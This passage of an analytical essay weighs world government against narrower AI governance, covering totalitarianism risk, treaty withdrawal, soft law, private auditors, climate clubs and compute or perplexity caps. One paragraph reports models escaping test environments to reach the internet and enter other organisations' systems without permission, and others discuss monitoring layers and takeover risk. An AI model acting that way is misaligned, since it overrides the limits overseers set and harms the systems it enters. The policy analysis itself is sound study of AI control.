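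But that 4% is the entire American population, so a government that believed in the danger would have ample reason to act even if it ignored foreigners. Rodrik says of the 2008 crisis that American regulators needed a better sense of the national interest, and someone could say the same about AI. A treaty can't do much if governments underestimate the danger, since those same governments would write it. It can do more if they accept the danger but each expects a rival to go ahead anyway.

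Rich countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones give up CFCs. If the leading AI states similarly compensated other countries for accepting a cap, for example with cheap access to the best permitted models, that would suggest they expected the cap to prevent real harm. If they instead relied on threats while keeping their own larger models, the other countries would have good reason to call the arrangement a cartel.

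## What is lost when nobody can leave?

Art dealers in Switzerland and New York could profit from the European Union's resale royalty because they were outside the Union. Nobody would be outside a worldwide rule, and Caplan and Hanson worry most about mistakes that would then last for centuries.

### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

Caplan's fullest account is "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). Ordinary dictators mostly want to stay in power, whereas totalitarian ones want to remake human behaviour and use terror and control of the economy to do it. Caplan asks why the worst totalitarian regimes were fairly short-lived. Nazi Germany lost a war. He thinks the Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died because the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing so many lives and so much wealth. He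 doesn't think economic failure forced the change, since both regimes were very secure while millions of people starved.

Totalitarian regimes are most vulnerable when power passes to a new leader, and free rivals make them more so. Senior officials see that people abroad are richer and happier and lose faith in their own system, and eventually one of them becomes leader. A regime can shut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it learns nothing from abroad and falls behind neighbours who may one day be strong enough to remove it. A totalitarian world government wouldn't face this choice because it would have no rivals, so it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

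New technology might also solve the succession problem, for example if brain scans exposed doubters within the ruling party or medicine kept one ruler alive indefinitely. Caplan thinks better surveillance would matter less, since the later Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

The historical evidence is thin, and Caplan himself counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice while sharing a border with a rich democracy, so free rivals don't always bring a regime down. Rivals can even help a tyrant. A reader commenting on Econlib (2005) pointed out that despots use foreign enemies to justify extraordinary powers, and that they would have none under a world federation.

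Caplan's 5% estimate for a lasting totalitarian world government was one of several, all of them partly guesswork by his own account.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents control it | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

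These figures imply that Caplan gives a single world government at most about a 20% chance, because 25% of 20% is already the full 5%. They also suggest that uniting the world makes lasting tyranny 250 times as likely, but some of that difference could come from tyrants who unite the world by conquest. Caplan plays this down, since he expects any world government to begin democratically. Bostrom suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subdue the rest, and he replied that rivals would catch up too quickly. Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of the American leaders, which supports him.

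Starting out democratic gives limited protection if a world government has to stay democratic for ever. In his essay for the Cato Institute, Somin imagines a world government with a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year and says the chance over a century is 37%. It is actually 63%, because 37% is the chance that the government stays free. He adds that such a government would have a monopoly on nuclear weapons, so nobody could deter it from using them on a rebellious city.

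### Rot, suicide and the stars

Hanson worries about decline as much as cruelty. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, he observes that large computer programs become harder to change as programmers add to them, until somebody replaces the programs. Legal systems grow more tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. But whole industries and ecosystems keep improving, because new competitors replace old ones. He asks which kind of system a world government would resemble, and leaves the question open.

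If a world government does rot, a tyrannical one might rot too. In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicted that the first world government could preserve itself even if it was harmful, because it would face no outside threats. He also predicted that it might promise too much and fail so badly that people would vow never to try again. Rot is therefore a reason to doubt that Caplan's worst case would last, although the collapse of the only government on Earth could itself be a catastrophe.

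Hanson also fears collective suicide, because over a very long period a single government needs only one self-destructive mood to end everything. A reader of Overcoming Bias calculated the odds using the suicide rate for individuals, 13.42 per 100,000 a year. A world government with that yearly risk would have a 98.7% chance of surviving a century but a 26% chance of surviving 10,000 years. Ten separate civilisations with the same risk would have about a 5% chance of all destroying themselves in that time. But if each of them could take the others with it, the chance that anyone survived would be about one in 670,000. Other readers likewise argued that war between states was the most likely way for humanity to kill itself and that a world government would end such wars.

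Hanson also expects a world government to be tempted to forbid people to settle other stars. Distant colonies could ignore its rules on matters such as population or economic competition, and *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, also on Overcoming Bias, argues that a single colony that got away could undo everything the rules had achieved. He considers such a ban the biggest remaining obstacle to humanity's spread through the galaxy, and in *Our Likely Future Filter*, on the same blog, he ranks it above nuclear war, from which he thinks civilisation would recover. But he also says the Earth can support advanced life for about another half a billion years. To keep people at home for good, a government would have to avoid rotting for all that time, which is hard to reconcile with his fear that a world government would rot.

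Hanson used to advise supporters of world government to wait until people had learned to govern better. He has since become more worried about a competent world government with bad goals. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, his example is a government that aims to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep its residents content, and does both so well that humanity shrinks comfortably towards extinction. Competence magnifies the effects of a government's aims, whether good or bad. That risk is worth taking when there are many societies, because the successful ones can spread, but a single world government would be the only attempt.

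### Where competition can lead

Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the opposite danger in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the hunter-gatherers around them, but their land fed more people, so they usually won fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer or a farmer's subject, though most people probably wouldn't have chosen it.

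AI could bring about something similar if digital minds come to do most of the world's work and can copy and modify themselves. The minds that work hardest would multiply, and they may lose whatever doesn't help them compete. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they are no longer conscious at all.

Assadi identifies three things that might prevent such a future. A world government could ban the practices that competition rewards. States could coordinate strongly without one. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals and live as it liked, as the Andaman islanders did before ships could reach them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

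P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the earlier remedies are missing. Somebody who thinks each is an even bet gets 12.5%. Assadi doesn't offer an estimate of his own. His point is that you need to be very confident about at least one remedy to dismiss the danger.

He also doesn't claim that an evolutionary future would be bad, and notes that competition produced much of what is good today. But his example of farming is a problem for Hanson, who values competition because it keeps cultures adaptive. Farming was adaptive, but it made the average person's life worse for a very long time.

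Assadi shares Caplan's fear of global tyranny and suggests that coordination between states may be more promising than a world government. His small-scale example is Alanya in Turkey, where fishers limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. Governments would find it much harder to police limits on computer chips among themselves, but they managed it with CFCs.

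### Does a narrow treaty grow into a world government?

Caplan uses environmental policy to show how the growth might happen. People find that unanimous treaties on one problem at a time don't work, so they write a broad treaty, put economic pressure on countries that refuse to join, and have an agency enforce it. Since nearly everything people produce affects the environment, the agency ends up running much of its members' economic policy, and a political union may follow.

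Assadi thinks an international body becomes a world government if it can directly compel governments to obey. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, does not become one by withholding help with nuclear power from a country that it thinks is building a bomb. He admits that the distinction is blurred, and isn't sure whether the United States was one state or several under its loose first constitution in the 1780s.

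The IAEA has gained powers. Its inspectors used to check mainly the nuclear material that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency approved a stronger agreement that lets inspectors ask for more information and visit undeclared places. But each country decides whether to accept it. Around 140 have, while Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not.

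The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, gained a power against some members' wishes. At first its inspectors could report that someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who had done it. In June 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to let them name the culprit, over Russia's objections. The inspectors still can't arrest anybody, and in the treaty's first 28 years no member used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another.

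Both bodies grew after a failure, and they gained powers to monitor and report but not to compel. The members of the nuclear treaty don't behave much like an emerging government either. In May 2026 their review conference ended without agreement on a final document for the third time in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The European Union, Caplan's main example, has grown far more. It began in 1951 as a common market in coal and steel for six countries. It now has a currency and laws that bind members who voted against them, though Britain was still able to leave.

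Enforcement of a compute cap may need to become more intrusive even without ambitious officials, because widely available technology is harder to police. In their chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba explain that inspection works for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are expensive and hard to hide. The IAEA can therefore cover the world by inspecting about a thousand facilities. By contrast, they write, a body that tried to stop the spread of tools for cyberattacks would need to be remarkably invasive because the technology is everywhere.

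Today's largest AI training runs resemble the nuclear case. But as algorithms improve, the cap may have to fall within a few years to what a single chip can do, and enforcing it would then be much more like policing cyberattacks. Because uranium has few uses, nuclear inspectors can ignore the people who use the electricity it generates, whereas chip inspectors would have to look at what ordinary businesses were computing. The authority would have to choose between letting the cap lapse and asking for powers the IAEA has never had.

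### The right to withdraw

A treaty can guard against this by letting members leave. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice and explain those events, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* sets out.

In 1993, after the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that one more day's notice was enough. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) still includes North Korea among the treaty's 191 members because lawyers dispute whether it ever validly left, although the dispute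 has not affected its nuclear weapons program.

The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that Iran would be the first country to withdraw since then. Iranian politicians raised the possibility in March 2026 and again in August. Analysts quoted in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) thought that threatening to leave might give Iran more leverage than leaving, so a right of withdrawal can weaken a limit even when nobody uses it.

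One departure in more than fifty years is a good record for most treaties, but it might not be good enough for a limit on AI if one uncontrolled system could harm everyone. A country that left could also exceed the limit much sooner. With 100,000 H100 chips, it could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's cap, in about eleven days, whereas North Korea took more than three years to test a bomb after leaving. The other members could keep the chips under joint control or demand several years' notice, but every measure that makes a sudden exit harder also makes it harder to escape a bad authority.

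The right to withdraw from a treaty belongs to governments, not to the people they govern. North Korea's government withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its citizens are still not free to leave the country. A withdrawal clause helps the people Caplan and Somin worry about only if some government uses it to offer them something better.

### How much risk of tyranny is worth taking?

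Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value in the future is 10%, and a world authority would cut it to 4%. Let q be the chance of permanent tyranny that the authority adds, and s the share of the future's value that such a tyranny would destroy. Leaving other costs aside, the authority is worth having only if

q × s < 10% − 4% = 6%.

| What permanent tyranny would destroy | s | q must be below |
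|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the future's value | 0.25 | 24% |
| Half of it | 0.5 | 12% |
| All of it, as extinction would | 1 | 6% |
| More than all of it, because most lives would be worse than no life | 2 | 3% |

The last row covers Caplan's suggestion that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If we take his figures at face value, creating a world government adds about 25 percentage points to the risk, so it passes the test only if tyranny would destroy less than about a quarter of the future's value. A narrow treaty with a 10% chance of growing into a world government adds only 2.5 points, and it passes in every row. The argument for a treaty therefore depends heavily on how likely it is to grow into one, which we can't determine from the histories of two inspectorates and the European Union.

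Nobody knows the other inputs either. In the 2024 study, the worried forecasters started from a risk of 20% and the sceptics from 0.12%. If an authority removed the same three fifths of the risk, q × s would have to be below 12% for the worried forecasters and below 0.07% for the sceptics. The size of the cut is also a guess, because it depends on whether the limit works and whether anyone leaves.

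Even the sign of q is uncertain. Without any limit, a company or government with a large lead in AI might impose its own tyranny, so an authority that prevented this could reduce the total risk.

The value of s depends mostly on how long the tyranny lasts. Caplan's estimates are for a tyranny that lasts a thousand years or more, which need not be permanent. If humanity would otherwise flourish for a million years, a tyranny that ended after a thousand would take up about 0.1% of that future, and almost any useful reduction in extinction risk would justify the risk of tyranny. People who care mainly about the next few generations would see a thousand-year tyranny as the loss of nearly everything.

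Caplan accepts this kind of reasoning. He writes in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he thinks people have usually exaggerated such dangers, so he would start with a figure much lower than 10%.

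## What do the critics propose instead, and what can it achieve?

Somebody who thinks the danger from AI is well below 10% may still want governments to act. In July 2026 more than 200 people signed a letter asking policymakers to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards benefiting humanity, with advice from economists and technology experts, according to *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (Deutscher, 2026). Over half were economists, and more than a dozen had won Nobel prizes. Erik Brynjolfsson, whose model predicts that AI will shift control towards the centre, helped to organise the letter. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Vinod Khosla signed it. The letter was brief, and Deutscher mentions no particular institution that it recommended.

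Critics of a world authority have made more specific proposals, which rely on overlapping local institutions, informal agreements, licensed private overseers or clubs of willing countries. The objections to a global authority also suggest how to judge these alternatives. The people in charge would need to know enough, have a good reason to act on what they know, and be able to reach everybody who could cause the harm.

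### Governing a commons

Polycentric governance means rule-making by many overlapping authorities, with none at the top. Its best-known scholar was Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that many people use together. Economists had often assumed that the users would ruin such a resource unless the government took it over or somebody owned it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had looked after their resources without either, some for centuries, and identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet.

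| Ostrom's condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on what the resource is and who may use it | Partly. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, but anyone can download an open-weight model |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Partly. Each company knows its own models best |
| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | No. Most of the people at risk have no say |
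| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Hardly. Outside evaluators depend on the companies for access |
| Penalties that start small and rise | For small lapses, but not for a failure that nobody can undo |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Not between American and Chinese developers |
| Governments that let users make their own rules | Uncertain, since competition law limits what rivals may agree |
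| In large systems, small groups nested inside larger ones | Possible, but mostly unbuilt |

Fishers also notice when the catch shrinks, and they usually have time to change the rules before the fish are gone, but AI developers may get no such warning. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's blog objected that the communities Ostrom studied wanted to preserve the resource as well as use it, whereas a taxi driver who calls self-driving cars unsafe may simply want to keep a job.

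In a 2010 article, Ostrom applied her approach to climate change and argued that people needn't wait for a global treaty, because many cuts in emissions also bring local benefits. A household that insulates its roof saves money, and a city with less traffic has cleaner air. She also listed drawbacks, including factories moving to places with laxer rules and people enjoying the benefits while leaving the effort to others. She thought a global agreement would still be needed but would work poorly without efforts at other levels.

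Some AI safety work has local benefits of this kind. A company that guards its models against theft protects its own trade secrets, and a hospital that tests diagnostic software protects its own patients. Ostrom's approach suits such cases well. It is much less useful for persuading a company to give up a profitable training run, because nearly all the benefit of restraint goes to other people.

### Soft law since 2023

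Thierer puts more weight on soft law, meaning informal rules, norms and agreements that no court enforces. He expects bureaucracy to give way to "adhocracy", in which governments, companies and professional bodies talk constantly and improvise solutions as problems appear. This approach draws on what developers know, and people can revise an informal norm in weeks. He argues that soft law may be the only option even where a danger justifies more caution.

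The United States tried this approach a month after Thierer's report, when seven companies made promises about safety and security. The White House announced the promises in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies joined that year, and Apple followed in July 2024, when the White House (2024) called the promises cornerstones of responsible innovation.

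Soft law didn't prevent government intervention, though. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration, which had set out to free AI from government, was preparing to become its gatekeeper because new models could find security flaws so quickly. The June order against Anthropic's models followed. Under the companies' promises, officials had no agreed procedure to follow once they became alarmed.

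Thierer's advice about communication has more support. The United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, though it can't prevent the accident itself.

### Licensed private overseers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, asks why people who dislike monopolies accept one in regulation. He fears that a single AI regulator would become a target for every profession that AI threatens. Lawyers and doctors, for example, might lobby it to require a licensed human to check whatever AI produces in their field. He proposes competing private overseers instead:

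1. A government commission licenses private organisations that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. Each organisation publishes safety and security standards. A developer can choose to join one, which then audits it every year.
3. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that its users cause by misusing its models. The protection doesn't cover reckless or deceitful conduct, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as one that escapes during testing.
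4. The commission audits the overseers and can take away their licences.

Ball built on *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, developers must choose a private regulator but can switch, and governments set the results that regulators must achieve. Ball makes joining voluntary, so that his system also competes with ordinary lawsuits. Dickinson prefers the courts, but Ball doubts that judges and juries should write the first safety standards.

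Private overseers could learn a great deal by seeing inside the companies, specialising in different kinds of model, and using AI to run tests. They could also pass safety information between rivals who worry that sharing it directly would break competition law. Having several overseers would let people compare their methods, which is the kind of discovery Hayek valued.

The obvious danger is that developers will choose whichever overseer is most lenient. Ball's answer is that when an overseer loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A company therefore has a reason to avoid a lax overseer if

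p × V > c,

where p is the yearly chance of losing the protection by choosing that overseer, V is what the protection is worth and c is what the company saves each year through laxer rules. If V is $1 billion and c is $50 million, p has to be above 5%. Should the commission act only after a major disaster, and the chance of one is 1% a year, the company expects to lose $10 million and save $50 million, so it will choose the lax overseer. Frequent checks on the overseers could raise p. But V can't be larger than the company itself, since protection from claims that it could never pay is worth nothing to it.

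The threat Ball has in mind is roughly what Arthur Andersen's clients faced in 2002, when the accounting firm collapsed after its failed audits of Enron and they had to find new auditors in a hurry. But the collapse left only four large accounting firms. When American prosecutors pursued one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled, reportedly in part because they feared destroying another firm. A commission might be just as reluctant to strip protection from half the AI industry.

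An experiment in India suggests a better safeguard. Factories in the state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors had found only 7% of plants breaking the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were instead assigned by lot, paid from a common fund and sometimes checked by a second team. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Under Ball's scheme, the commission could likewise assign auditors, though developers would then have less choice and overseers would compete less.

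### A club with a tariff

Licensing overseers at home does not bring in countries that prefer to stay out. William Nordhaus, the climate economist who replied to Weitzman's dismal theorem, proposed a way to do that without a world government. *Climate Clubs* (2015) describes a club whose members agree to charge at least a set price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all goods from non-members.

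Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide. A country that suffers a tenth of the damage has reason to charge its own polluters only $2.50. It will join the club and charge $25 if

t × X > C − B,

where t is the tariff, X is its exports to the club, C is the extra cost of the higher carbon price and B is its own share of the climate benefit.

Nordhaus tested this in a model with 15 regions, carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, the club collapsed. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in nearly every region, but at $100 even a 10% tariff was far from enough. This is because firms make the cheapest cuts first. If each further cut costs a fixed amount more than the last, quadrupling the carbon price multiplies the total cost by 16. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders wouldn't retaliate, and he wanted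 trade law to forbid retaliation.

A tariff looks too weak to enforce limits on AI. If a country exports a fifth of its output to the club, a 10% tariff costs it at most 2% of output a year. A government that expects unrestricted AI to raise its growth from 2% to 5% would gain more than that in the first year.

Withholding chips would hurt more, and would also make the forbidden training runs harder. The Montreal Protocol did something similar by restricting trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Because so few firms make advanced chips, a small club of countries could cut off everyone else. But Ball thinks American export controls have already pushed China to invest more heavily in its own chips and will stop working once China succeeds, so the threat gets weaker each time someone uses it.

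A club must also choose its limit, so it faces the knowledge problem on a smaller scale. If outsiders set different limits, the club could at least compare them with its own, but those outsiders could still cause a disaster that reaches its members.

### The accord and its auditors

The newest soft law is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee all of this.

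Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also reported models that went beyond their tests. Even so, the accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

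In December the companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, adds that each company "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by the January date. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

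These auditors may learn things that no government inspector knows. But each company hires its own, as the Gujarat factories did, and the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. Even an honest auditor will have trouble deciding what counts as safe. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out in a June critique of a proposed AI governance framework that nobody has agreed on how to test for loss of control, or even for help with biological and chemical weapons. The accord also covers six American companies, so it leaves out every Chinese developer.

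### What a six-week delay achieves

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also make companies safer. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people do this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The evidence is his own experience, and a company recruiting against rivals may overrate its influence. He also acknowledges that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

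Anthropic has since gone further and delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's argument that six weeks is a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay can hurt Anthropic, but its effect on the world looks much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of its length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

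Amodei also wants companies to wait before using a new model to help build better ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment, and he suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. The forecasters expect this wait to have more effect than the training delay if companies keep to it as AI takes over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
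|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer wait is based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait but stays modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

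Häggström (2026) is less patient. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he revises his comparison of Amodei's earlier plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the lower speed to 85, a much smaller reduction.

If the Race to the Top works as Amodei describes, other companies should soon announce delays of their own. The companies' staff seem doubtful. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter calling for an international effort, 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

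### How much can partial restraint do?

| Approach | Would the people in charge know enough? | Would they have reason to act? | Whom would it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polycentric governance | Yes, about local harms | Where safety also pays locally | Anyone who gains by ignoring the others |
| Soft law | Developers know most, but lack agreed tests | Reputation, and fear of something stricter | Companies and countries that don't sign |
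| Private overseers | Probably more than officials would | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Developers that don't join, and most foreign ones |
| A club | It would still have to guess the right limit | Yes, while it controls something outsiders need | Outsiders that can supply themselves |

An approach can be useful even if it misses some developers. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, so the total risk is 9.6%. If six of them halve their own risk and the other four do nothing, the total falls by more than a quarter, to 6.8%, without a world authority.

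It is harder to keep a dangerous kind of system from existing at all, because one developer is enough to build it. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If they all stopped tomorrow, they could delay the most advanced AI by about that long before Chinese developers caught up. He opposes a pause partly for this reason, and believes that a slower pace and the right precautions can make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slowdown, which American companies can't provide without China's agreement.

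## How do the objections apply to the AI limits now proposed?

The United States and China would have to sign something like MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, to gain the many years that Lifland thinks necessary. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence everywhere, perhaps for decades. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, asks only that leading developers agree on common limits to their models' abilities. The AI Futures Project has drafted several limits that the US government could impose at home, and expects international ones to be broadly similar. The table includes two of these domestic limits, a rule on how companies divide their compute and a cap on the risk each company may take.

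| | Draft treaty | Common limits | Compute shares | Monthly risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP; runs above 10²² need approval | A perplexity score that developers choose together | At least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | For example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company |
| Who may change it | The treaty's director for 30 days, then the US and China jointly | Developers, by agreement | The government, guided by tests of ability | The government |
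| Who checks | American and Chinese inspectors at declared sites | Developers, under shared transparency standards | Auditors inside each company | Several outside assessors |
| Exemptions | Safety tests, self-driving cars, medicine, anything else the director thinks safe | For developers to settle | Code that would reveal a model's design | Any project that assessors find safe enough |
| Duration | Until people can build superintelligence safely | Until monitoring reaches an agreed milestone | A year or so, if the US acts alone | The same |
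| Way out | Countries outside lose access to AI chips | Voluntary, so a company can quit | The US can speed up if China draws level | The same |

The draft treaty requires every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to move within 120 days to a site that inspectors can visit. Governments must give 14 days' notice before anyone moves the chips again. The treaty also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. MIRI thinks inspectors could police this ban partly by interviewing researchers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

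The compute-share rule relies more on companies' own interests. It leaves them 5% of their compute for making models more capable. Officials would struggle to tell that work from safety research, since most projects involve both, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that used its safety share to improve its products would be paying for work that benefits its rivals. The AI Futures Project would start the safety share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it once the rules were working.

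### The proposals against the objections

| | Draft treaty | Common limits | Compute shares | Monthly risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge required | A level safely below the danger | Which scores bring which abilities | Little at first, more to adjust the shares | The odds of disaster at each company |
| Discretion granted | Little above the cap, a great deal below it | Little, if everyone measures alike | Little | A great deal |
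| Experiments lost | All larger training runs and much research | Models beyond the agreed score | Most capability research at leading companies | Projects that assessors think too risky |
| Cartel risk | High for countries without a vote | High, since competitors write the rule | Newcomers without customers suffer most | Assessors may favour companies they know |
| Exit kept | Almost none | Yes | Yes, by other countries | Yes, by other countries |

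MIRI concedes much of the knowledge objection. It would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training or knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. It therefore set its compute cap below the level that 50 to 100 models had already reached by mid-2025. MIRI could choose a low cap while knowing little about the danger, but that doesn't show whether the cap would do more good than harm. It acknowledges that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets. It accepts these losses because many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. That reason doesn't apply to a reader who shares the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12%.

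Pachocki's limit handles improvements in algorithms better than a compute cap does. A more efficient algorithm lowers a model's perplexity, so developers can't use one to get around the limit as they could with a compute cap. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calls perplexity a natural measure for limits of this kind.

However, perplexity misses a lot. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, and most of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities to arrive at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded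 MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

Companies also measure perplexity differently. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and OpenAI's scores are averages per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 70. One splits the passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.70, while the other uses 125 and scores 0.56. A limit that barred scores below 0.6 would stop only the second model. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would restrain Anthropic first. That would raise a rival's costs even if nobody at OpenAI intended it. Developers could avoid the problem by measuring error per character, though differences in training data would still make comparisons difficult.

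The monthly risk limit would be the most demanding for officials. The AI Futures Project based its example of 1% on the assumption that the transition to very advanced AI carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover at full speed, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach that 40% in about 17 months. Even perfect enforcement would therefore leave an enormous risk. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. And if assessors underestimated a company's monthly risk by one percentage point, they could allow it to run twice the intended risk.

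### The licence inside the cap

The draft treaty gives officials far more discretion than a flat cap would. Anyone who wants to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations must first hand over the code and give officials access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector must then both approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10²² operations costs about $7,000, so many university projects would need the consent of two governments.

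These projects could use only methods on an approved list. MIRI would treat a new method as evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. This is close to the opposite of what Kirzner wanted, because it penalises people for discovering something the authority hadn't thought of. MIRI agrees that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues for the ban because better algorithms would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and governments may be unable to monitor those computers and shouldn't want to. It also notes that progress can be sudden, citing an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of normal improvement.

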